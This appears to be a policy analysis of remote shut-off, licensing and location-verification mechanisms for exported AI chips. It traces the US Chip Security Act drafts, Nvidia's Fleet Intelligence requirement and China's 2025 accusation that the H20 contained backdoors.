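| Country removed from a geofence | Each chip checks its position weekly | Same day | Day 7 |
| Shut-off added by update | Three months to write; three more for the owner to install everywhere | Month 3 | Month 6 |
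| Support withdrawn | 0.45 percent of chips fail each year; new programs need newer firmware after four years | About 45 chips in the first year | Most still run, but only old programs |

When throttling took effect would depend on what triggered it. If chips were throttled to 1 percent of their normal performance, RAND's figure, a data centre with 10,000 chips would be left with the output of 100.

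The licence rows make the owner's position look a little better than it would be. A large training run uses thousands of chips in sync, so losing the first 1,700 would interrupt it on the first day. A company that rents chips out one at a time would lose its capacity gradually and could decide which customers to drop. Still, even six days would give a minister time to call officials in Washington, which a kill switch would not. With 24 days, a hospital could move its work to other machines.

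### What "no kill switch" leaves open

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Even if this is true, it describes the chips as they are now, and an importer will own them for years. The importer also needs to know whether the maker could later add a shut-off with a signed update, or whether that would require new hardware.

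Petrie's scattered circuits and Ma and Forzani's memory throttles must be built into a chip when it is manufactured and cannot be added later by an update. They are therefore a risk to an importer's future orders, but not to the chips it has already installed.

By contrast, firmware alone could provide a basic version of offline licensing and geofencing. Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100 lists secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature at start-up, and rollback protection, which prevents a return to older versions. Petrie infers that the chip has the main security features licensing would need, though he could not tell how much secure memory was free. He also expects licensing to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because those had to recognise what a chip was being used for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying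 Responsible AI Development* describes secure boot as already an extreme form of throttling. An H100 will not start with the wrong firmware, and an update could also make it stop if it lacks a licence.

Suppose a chip has no shut-off routine but depends on its maker's signed updates to stay secure. A researcher finds a fault that lets one cloud customer read another's data, and the maker releases a single file that repairs the fault and adds a licence check. Refusing the file would leave the owner's customers exposed, but once it is installed, rollback protection would stop the owner from returning to the earlier version. The owner could first try the file on a few machines, which would reveal a check that began at once but might miss one that lay dormant until a certain date.

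The maker's statement that the chip had no kill switch was true on the day of sale, but it did not protect this owner. Until the spring, three things protected the owner: the maker was unwilling to write such a file, writing it would take months, and the owner was free to decline it. Some proposals would take away that freedom. CNAS wants its security module to leave users "no choice but to update" when someone finds a flaw. That is sensible security practice, but it would also force users to accept anything else in the file. Petrie suggests that governments could compel the update, or that owners who declined could lose their warranty or their favourable treatment when they next apply to buy chips.

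A shut-off that the maker could add later is not as bad as one already in place. Most phones and laptops also depend on updates that only the maker can sign, and few people would say that they contain kill switches. An existing switch can be used at any time without warning. Adding one takes engineers, a signature and the owner's cooperation, and owners who heard what the update had done elsewhere could keep their old firmware. An isolated data centre that can tolerate unrepaired faults could refuse updates for years, but a public cloud could not.

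### If attackers capture the switch

Nvidia's main objection to built-in controls is that somebody else would get hold of them. It calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and says they create single points of failure. It cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

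CNAS replies that on-chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure "back doors". In a later piece, from December, CNAS (2024) cited Apple's Secure Enclave as proof that such hardware can serve its owner. This module in iPhones and MacBooks accepts only legitimate software, which helps deter theft. Nvidia rejected the phone comparison because features such as remote wiping are optional and the user controls them. It likened a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia is right on this point. The Secure Enclave shows that engineers can build robust security hardware, but an importer also cares who can use such hardware to shut off its chips.

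Petrie's reply is better because it depends on how the switch works. Someone who stole the key to a command-driven kill switch could stop every chip that was online, but the key to a licensing scheme would only let them issue licences, which keep chips running. That would ruin the scheme as an export control but would not hurt the chips' owners. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or cut off the delivery of licences. Petrie proposes storing encrypted backups in several places, making licences last for days and, in an emergency, sending them by satellite or carrying them in on a storage device.

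Even with these precautions, an attacker who obtained the firmware-signing key could sign an update that halts the chips. That danger exists today, with or without a kill switch, and Nvidia's warning about single points of failure applies to its own key. Petrie notes that an attacker could steal such a key or recruit an employee to tamper with the firmware. But the attacker would still have to get the malicious update onto the machines, a step that a built-in kill switch would make unnecessary.

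A licensing service can also fail without being attacked. Nvidia (2025) warns that when virtual machines using its virtual GPU software shut down improperly, their licences can stay reserved for seven days, so a paying customer with many short-lived machines can run out. Nvidia suggests shortening the period for which each machine borrows a licence, but for a national data centre this would leave less time to repair a fault in the licensing service before licences expired.

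These defences are all meant to keep the key from outsiders. The importer's larger worry is the exporter state, which might lawfully hold the key or order its holder to stop issuing licences. *Resourced Authority* (2026) uses the same kind of expiring licence in a scheme for controlling AI agents. It treats whoever holds the signing key as the governing authority, and custody of the key as a matter of trust that engineering does not settle. Ansari similarly thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states will not accept a single point of geopolitical leverage over their chips.

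## What the Chip Security Act would require, and what Nvidia already requires

In early December 2026, no US law required exported AI chips to report their location or include a shut-off. The Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect smuggled chips, was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Its sponsors had rewritten it several times since May 2025. The earliest plan included a way to disable chips, so importers have reason to read the changes closely.

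Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters before the bill appeared that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale. He also wanted rules to prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the first version of the U.S. Congress's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. Foster and a Republican colleague, Bill Huizenga, led the House version, which has the same requirements. Both versions required a study of measures like the start-up block, rather than the block itself.

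### From locating chips to detecting diversion

The May texts gave the Department of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification. After that, companies could export or re-export an AI chip, or transfer it within a foreign country, only if it was "outfitted with" a mechanism for checking its location. The texts gave no examples of such a mechanism, but "outfitted" suggests something in the chip or its software.

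A House rewrite of 15 July, the U.S. Congress's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to one year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". It also listed methods that Commerce could accept:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular certificates from a company with headquarters in the United States, if it keeps secure control of the chips
- pings from a landmark server
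- any other method that Commerce thinks can establish a chip's location with significant confidence

With that list, an exporter might comply without adding anything to the chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further rewrite by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. Its main clauses, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require a reliable way to check whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". They would no longer require the chip's location as such.

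Huizenga kept that aim in the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which he drafted on 28 June as an addition to the defence bill. It defines destinations of concern as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the Commerce Secretary chooses. The Secretary could therefore add an importer's own country without a vote in Congress.

| | May 2025 bills | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
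|---|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement in force | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year | Within one year |
| What a check must establish | Location | Location | Whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern | Same as March |
| What companies must report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Same as May | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not gone astray | Same as March, if Commerce chooses to require it |
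| Commerce's record of locations and users | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Later requirements | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory if Commerce identifies any | Optional | Optional |

If the president signed the June version on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to report to Congress on which methods it favours, until late September to publish draft rules and until the end of the year to finish them. With the same signing date, the May 2025 timetable would have put location checks in force by the end of June 2027. Rehman, a blogger without legal training who expects dangerous AI soon, thinks a year is far too long. Rehman assumes, without giving evidence, that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip companies' trade body, pressed for the delay.

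The choice of methods favours American cloud companies. An American firm that runs its own data centre in Malaysia could certify that all its chips are accounted for, while a Malaysian rival would probably have to accept audits or pings. The June text lets Commerce accept certificates from other firms it considers reliable, but those certificates still depend on an American company controlling the chips. Commerce may also set different rules for different regions and companies, so neighbouring countries could face quite different checks.

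The change in what companies must report could matter more to an honest owner than the choice of method. The May bills required a licence holder to report a chip only on credible information that something was wrong. The March text required a report whenever a check still failed to confirm that nothing was wrong after a reasonable time for repairs. As the Tokyo example showed, a strict ping may often fail to confirm the location of a chip that has never moved. If Commerce adopts the stricter reporting rule, the signal speed it chooses will help determine how many law-abiding companies have to report their chips.

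Those files could become a worldwide register, because every version of the bill lets the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and check both however it thinks appropriate. The CAIS Action Fund has given an assurance that location data would stay with companies unless they had evidence of diversion. That describes the reporting duty in the 2025 texts but leaves out the record Commerce could keep.

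The drafters seem to have been unsure about this power. The August 2025 draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. Congress, 2025), contains a bracketed question: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June 2026 text still doesn't fully answer it, but it widens the group that would have to supply the data. The May 2025 text covered only licence holders. Under the June 2026 text, Commerce could ask anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security.

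Some countries restrict the export of data, and the June text requires Commerce to work out how its rules can apply there. That might give an importer some room to negotiate over who holds the records.

The Act would mainly affect future purchases, because its requirements apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur could apparently keep its installed chips as they are, but might have to add a mechanism before selling them to another Malaysian company. The record can also include chips that have already left the United States.

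### How the disablement study disappeared

Both May 2025 bills directed Commerce to study further mechanisms within a year. These included "workload verification", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The second phrase would cover a kill switch, a throttle or a chip that will not run without a licence.

Under the May bills, if Commerce found a mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require it in new exports within two years of finishing the study. Remote disablement could therefore have become compulsory within three years of enactment, without another vote.

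The clean draft of 29 August 2025 omits the items on modifying chips and workload verification. The drafters probably removed both in July, because that month's rewrite renumbers the list as if they were gone. The June 2026 amendment did not restore either item.

With the item removed, Commerce would no longer have to study disablement, but it still could, because the list ends with "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of the chips. Expiring licences and geofencing are plainly such methods. The list also retains an item on preventing the "disabling" of chips, which concerns protection against tampering.

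Two other edits since August 2025 do more for importers. The bill would now let Commerce decline to impose mechanisms its study had identified, whereas earlier texts required it to act. The drafters also removed one of the purposes for which Commerce could add mechanisms. The 2025 texts let it look for mechanisms that served "any national security or foreign policy objective" it considered appropriate, so it could have studied a shut-off as a means of pressure in a trade dispute. The June list covers compliance, smuggling and orderly implementation, but it also includes the broad aim of ensuring US technology leadership.

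### Not ordering a kill switch is not banning one

The July 2025 draft was the first to mention kill switches. It provided that nothing in the Act should be "construed as directing" the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The phrase became "construed as requiring" in August and is "construed to direct" in the June 2026 text.

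Under all three wordings, the Act does not require Commerce to impose a kill switch. Commerce could still impose one if another provision allowed it, because none of the wordings forbids it.

The June amendment does contain another clause that might allow it. With the same signing date as before, it could work like this:

1. By the end of 2028, Commerce assesses possible improvements to its chip security mechanisms. It uses the "any other method" item to examine expiring licences.
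2. It concludes that licences would improve compliance with export law, which is one of the listed purposes, and reports this to Congress.
3. By the end of 2030, it uses its power to require "enhanced" or "additional" mechanisms, and exporters may then ship only chips that stop when their licence runs out.

Commerce could do all this while agreeing that the Act had never directed it to.

There is a reasonable case for reading the Act more strictly, as ruling out kill switches. The first mechanisms exist to detect diversion, which a kill switch does not do, so it would be odd to call one an "enhancement" of them. The list of things the Act does not direct includes both kill switches and applying its requirements to chips inside the United States. Congress presumably means to rule out the domestic requirements altogether, and if so it may mean to rule out kill switches too. Commerce must also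 prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks. A chip company could make all these arguments if it challenged a kill-switch rule.

It might struggle to get a court hearing, because the June text applies a section of the 2018 export control law that exempts export decisions from most of the usual court challenges to agency rules. Commerce's interpretation would probably settle the matter.

Supporters of chip security sometimes treat the clause as a ban. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the draft bill as avoiding mandatory kill switches and prohibiting features that could disable a chip "without due process". The words "due process" are not in the May, July or August 2025 texts or the June 2026 amendment. CSIS also writes that the bill "defers" performance throttling until after a feasibility study, which is more accurate and is inconsistent with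 a ban.

Congress could write a real ban in one sentence: "The Secretary may not require any mechanism that can stop or slow a chip." The ban would also have to cover Commerce's enforcement powers outside the Act, which the June text leaves unchanged. Commerce already attaches conditions to export licences, so an official who could not require a kill switch under the Act might still try to make one a condition of a particular sale.

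The clause still helps importers. No one could argue that Congress has demanded a shut-off, and an official who wanted one would have to defend the choice in public. But the clause protects importers only while the Commerce Department does not want a shut-off, and that could change because they would own the chips through several changes of government.

The clause's other promise is also weaker now. The 2025 drafts did not direct Commerce to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The June text changes this to "meaningfully undermine", so someone could argue that a small new weakness is acceptable.

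### The case for the Act and the case against

Most supporters begin with the problem of smuggling. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, complains that "we have no idea where they go" once the most advanced chips are sold. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, endorsed the bill as a way to keep such technology from America's adversaries. Support is bipartisan, and the original House sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats. The sponsors also argue that being able to check chips would allow larger exports.

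The act would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), estimated that carrying out the March version would cost $12 million in appropriated funds from 2026 to 2031. That is about $2 million a year, or 1 percent of BIS's 2025 budget. The estimate excludes what companies would spend on servers, audits and firmware.

Trade associations for technology and semiconductor companies object that the technology is untested. In a letter, they ask for years of additional review and want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. In a point-by-point reply, the CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at global scale without first deploying it. It adds that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location would be a minor technical change.

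The CAIS Action Fund is right about the circularity, but the associations also have a point, because the published tests were small and no one was trying to cheat. A gradual start would address both concerns, and the June text allows one by letting Commerce set different rules for different regions. Commerce could begin with a few countries where diversion is common, measure how often chips that have not been diverted fail the check, and then extend the system.

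Nvidia has been more positive than the industry about whether location verification is feasible. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had also told Foster in private that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster is not neutral, since he helped write the bill, but there is little reason to doubt the private remark because it is close to what Nvidia had already said in public. The remark does not settle whether the checks would withstand determined smugglers.

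Rehman complains that the Act is too weak. The June text, like the March one, accepts "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for the inspector's visit. The alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest this is a serious gap. Commerce could close it in its rules, but the Act would not require it to.

China objects for different reasons. In July 2026, congressional leaders moved to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the defence bill. Beijing responded by denouncing the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

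### Into the defence bill

The Act is most likely to become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its 2027 version on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Negotiators from both chambers then had to agree on a final text.

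Tim Scott's approval mattered because Cotton's bill had gone to his Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, the day Huang testified. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled his support. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defense bill, along with a bill restricting chip sales to China and another restricting chip-making equipment.

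As of 4 December the final text had not appeared, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. Measures can be dropped late in the process. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to have a different chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence package.

Negotiators can also change the wording. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the Act still allows a choice of methods. An importer who wants to know about disablement can check whether the kill-switch clause in the final text says "may not require" and whether Commerce can still add mechanisms later.

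### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory for some

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as optional software for its customers. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, unlike giants such as Amazon and Microsoft. The announcement came three days before Huang's Senate testimony, and Bloomberg called it a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

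Martin reports that Nvidia markets the tool as a free service for viewing a company's GPUs around the world, monitoring their health and using cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them. The tool uses readings from the server and the delay in its communications to check whether a chip is at its authorised site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay is the same kind of evidence a ping provides.

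Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That would still leave some doubt about whether a chip is in Singapore or Johor.

The health readings may be more sensitive for an owner than the location, because temperature and power figures show roughly how hard a chip is working and when. A rival could use them to estimate how much of its capacity a cloud company had rented out, and a foreign government could use them to tell when a large training run had started.

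The customer can see the data, and Nvidia says the tool is meant to let customers verify their chips' identity and location for audits by BIS. Nvidia can probably see the data too, because it offers Fleet Intelligence as a managed service, which normally means that the supplier runs the system that collects the readings. The announcement does not cover how long Nvidia would keep the records or when it would hand them over without the customer's consent. The software is also open source, so a customer's engineers can read the code to check what it sends, but not what happens to the data afterwards.

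Nvidia's announcement doesn't mention a way to stop or slow a chip through the tool, a start date, or a penalty for customers who refuse the tool. The obvious penalty would be to reject a customer's next order, as Nvidia did when it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. A neocloud that cannot buy new chips will lose its customers within a few years.

Refusing to use Fleet Intelligence could also make it harder to get a licence. In November 2026 BIS issued rules that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his honest customers now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped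 to win approvals. BIS has not made the tool a condition of getting a licence, but if resellers expect it to help, few neoclouds in those countries will want to apply without it.

The requirement leaves a large gap for smuggling because it would not apply to the shell companies in CNAS's estimate, which buy from resellers. It would have applied to a company like Megaspeed, which presented itself as a cloud provider. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs in November 2026, fewer than CNAS's middle estimate of the number smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Nvidia says it will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

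Nvidia's requirement gives importers fewer formal protections than the Act would. Under the Act, Commerce would have to consult the public, consider local data laws and prioritise confidentiality when it added new mechanisms. Nvidia can change its conditions of sale whenever its contracts allow. A neocloud in Johor that disliked those conditions could buy from an American rival such as AMD, but once the Act took effect, its rules would cover AMD's data-centre chips too.

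## China's accusation that the H20 contained a backdoor

In July 2025, when no US law required exported AI chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about the H20. The regulator was concerned that someone abroad could already track the chips and shut them off through "backdoors", a term with several meanings.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a deliberate, undisclosed way to access or control a device without its owner's consent. Three other things can give an outsider similar power.

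| | Deliberate? | Does the owner know? | Already in the device? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | No | Yes | A hidden routine that halts a chip on a secret command |
| Accidental vulnerability | No | Only once someone finds it | Yes | Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors |
| Disclosed management feature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Remote wiping of a lost phone |
| Feature that could be added later | Yes | Perhaps | No | A licence check that arrives in a signed update |

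An attacker can do as much harm through an accidental flaw as through a backdoor, so an owner wants both closed. But only a backdoor shows that the maker, or someone with access to its work, acted in bad faith. An accidental flaw effectively becomes a backdoor if the maker finds it and leaves it open so that a government can use it.

A shut-off required by a published law would not be a backdoor, because buyers could read about it before ordering, though they might dislike it as much as a backdoor. Nvidia uses the word more loosely when it calls the Clipper chip a backdoor, since the US government announced that chip publicly.

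### The summons of 31 July 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced the meeting in four sentences, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It required Nvidia to explain the "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold to China and to submit supporting materials. The state news agency Xinhua called these "proof materials" in a report carried by China Daily as *China's cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (2025). The CAC did not say publicly whether it wanted source code, circuit designs or test results. Its charge was also easier to support because it covered vulnerabilities as well as backdoors, and almost any complex chip has some vulnerabilities.

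The CAC gave little evidence. It said serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light but described none of them. It noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. It also said American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that the technologies for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them off remotely were "already mature".

The lawmakers' proposal, the Chip Security Act, had not moved through Congress since May (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). It concerned future exports rather than the H20s that China already had. The experts' remark doesn't establish much about the H20 either, because engineers could put a mature technology in a chip but may not have done so. Some English versions left out this distinction. According to the news report that the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted on his blog,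 the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking" (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. If Nvidia had refused to fix a security defect, it would have faced a fine of at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, according to Geopolitechs. The greater danger was a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American memory-chip maker, on 31 March 2023 and failed the company seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

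In Nvidia's case, officials had not used the words "cybersecurity review" when Geopolitechs wrote about it. Experts cited in TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* described the summons as an early supervisory step. Nvidia had already been under a separate Chinese antitrust investigation since December 2024.

### The missing technical evidence

On 1 August a People's Daily commentator demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, as Reuters reported in teiss' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. The China Media Project found that the piece was a post on the paper's WeChat account and never appeared in print, though news outlets around the world treated it as a rebuke from the Communist Party's main newspaper. Its young writer signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". The post was closer to a taunt, and much easier to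 disown than a formal commentary in print, which would have conveyed the leadership's settled view.

On 10 August an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV called the H20 unsafe and added two complaints unrelated to backdoors, that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly. It said consumers could choose not to buy it (The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025)).

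The American experts remain unidentified. In *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), the German technology site heise online questioned who they were and said it knew of no confirmation that the technology was mature. The experts probably wrote policy papers like those from CNAS and Petrie. If so, they were describing what Nvidia could do.

*Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, reviews authoritative Chinese commentary on Nvidia's chips into 2026. It traces the security argument to the summons and the People's Daily post, and mentions no American policy paper or test result behind either.

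As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20, such as a routine extracted from the firmware, a photograph of an unexplained circuit, or a recording of a command that stopped a chip. This counts somewhat against the accusation, because China had the chips, capable engineers and an obvious reason to publicise a discovery. It is not conclusive, because an intelligence service might keep such a discovery to itself, and inspectors could miss a well-hidden circuit.

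### What a denial can prove

Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". On 5 August it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote it, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

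The post does not mention China, the CAC or the H20. Reber addresses "pundits and policymakers" who want kill switches, so he seems to have been writing for Washington at least as much as for Beijing. He recommends "independent validation" as part of good security but names no outside laboratory that has validated Nvidia's chips and gives no test results.

A denial is weak evidence because a guilty company would also issue one. Suppose an importer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a chip has a backdoor. A maker with nothing to hide will certainly deny it, and a maker with a backdoor will deny it 95 percent of the time. After hearing the denial, the importer should put the chance at:

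(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 1) = 4.8 percent

Nvidia's denial carries more weight because lying would be risky. The wording is unusually flat and leaves the company no room for excuses. If somebody found a backdoor, Nvidia would lose customers everywhere, and its shareholders could sue. But this risk deters lying only if discovery is fairly likely, and a government that had asked for the backdoor would have little wish to punish the lie. Nvidia's executives can also vouch only for what they know, and they might not know about a backdoor added by a rogue employee or a spy agency.

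Reber wrote that Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, works with the user's "knowledge and consent". The part about consent is out of date, because Nvidia now plans to make the software compulsory for overseas neoclouds. It is still not a backdoor, since Nvidia has disclosed it publicly.

### Trackers in the boxes

A week after Nvidia's post, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. Officials often hid the trackers in the packaging, and in one case they were inside the servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). They were not in the chips, and some were about the size of a smartphone. The agencies involved, thought to include BIS and the FBI, chose shipments they considered likely to be diverted to China.

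Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products. Dell said it was not aware of such a government programme, and Supermicro would not discuss its security practices. Reuters could not establish when or how officials inserted the trackers. Smugglers evidently knew about the trackers, because they had begun to check shipments for them and sometimes removed them.

The trackers are evidence that American officials are willing to follow hardware in secret. SiliconANGLE cited an older example from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, in which the US government inserted surveillance tools into routers being shipped abroad. A manufacturer's promise alone will not reassure a buyer who remembers this, since someone else can tamper with the hardware in transit.

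However, the trackers are evidence against hidden tracking in the chips. Investigators who could locate any Nvidia chip would have little need to tape a device the size of a phone inside a carton. This argument is not conclusive, because an intelligence agency might have such a capability and refuse to share it with investigators, who could expose it in court. The trackers are still better evidence about the chips than anything the CAC published.

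### What China bought afterwards

Chinese authorities discouraged purchases of the H20 without announcing a ban. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities sent notices to a range of companies, advising most strongly against using the chip for government or national security work. Within a week, Chinese trade press reported that Tencent, one of the country's largest internet companies, had enough GPUs and no plans to buy H20s, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025).

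On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The formal rules followed in January 2026. They required an outside laboratory to check each chip's capabilities and limited sales to China to half the number sold to American customers, according to Wang and Delach. The chips come from Taiwan, but the arrangement included a 25 percent tariff on those that passed through the United States on their way to China. A buyer already worried about tampering might well dislike that route.

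Beijing was now the one holding back sales. Wang and Delach write that early in 2026 it authorised three companies to buy 400,000 H200s, but the companies had not placed orders, and officials were considering requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips with each order. In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

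That month Beijing prepared to let selected companies buy a limited number of the chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that the companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. The first deliveries, to Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, arrived by August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

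By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, whose report AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Weak demand was not the problem, since a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

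On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and its forecast now included no sales of them there (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

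Either government's politics could explain the halt.

Nvidia may still have a large Chinese business in weaker products. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules, at a total list price above $35 billion.

### Fear, bargaining or protection

Beijing may have raised the alarm because it feared hidden controls, wanted something from Washington, or wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Each motive would lead to somewhat different behaviour.

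| Motive | What Beijing would be expected to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of hidden controls | Keep Nvidia's chips out of sensitive work and demand proof before admitting more | Warned most strongly against government use, then admitted some H200s without publishing any proof |
| Bargaining with Washington | Raise the accusation around trade talks and relax after a concession | Summoned Nvidia days after talks, but kept tight limits after the US approved the H200 |
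| Protection of Chinese chipmakers | Admit foreign chips only where Chinese ones fall short | Made buyers justify the H200 and wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running models |

China's fear of a backdoor in government systems was probably sincere. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned that manufacturers might control foreign chips through hidden signals, and suggested domestic chips for people in sensitive posts. A ministry does not need proof of a backdoor to choose domestic chips, because wrongly trusting a foreign chip could do so much harm.

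Fear of a backdoor explains Beijing's later decisions less well. The H200 is in the same Nvidia chip family as the H20, so a backdoor in one would be a good reason to suspect the other. Yet Beijing let private companies have some H200s to train AI models. Keeping most of the chips abroad would keep them out of China's infrastructure, but it would not stop Washington from shutting them off.

The timing is consistent with China using the accusation as a bargaining tactic. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came just after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on the H20. A summons and a WeChat post are also easy to drop if talks go well. But Washington had already made its concession on the H20, and China's commerce ministry denied having asked for it. When the Trump administration went further and approved the H200, Beijing did not respond by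 opening its market. Beijing may have been holding out for even better chips, but its public conduct doesn't show that.

Protectionism accounts for more of what Beijing did, especially its insistence that buyers explain why they could not use a Chinese chip. *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, pointed out that the American aim of keeping China dependent on US technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. US officials had stated that aim openly. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after two members of Trump's cabinet called it outdated and said that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

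The orders for 3 million graphics cards don't fit this explanation well, because Chinese manufacturers could replace weaker chips most easily. But Beijing may still block the cards from being imported.

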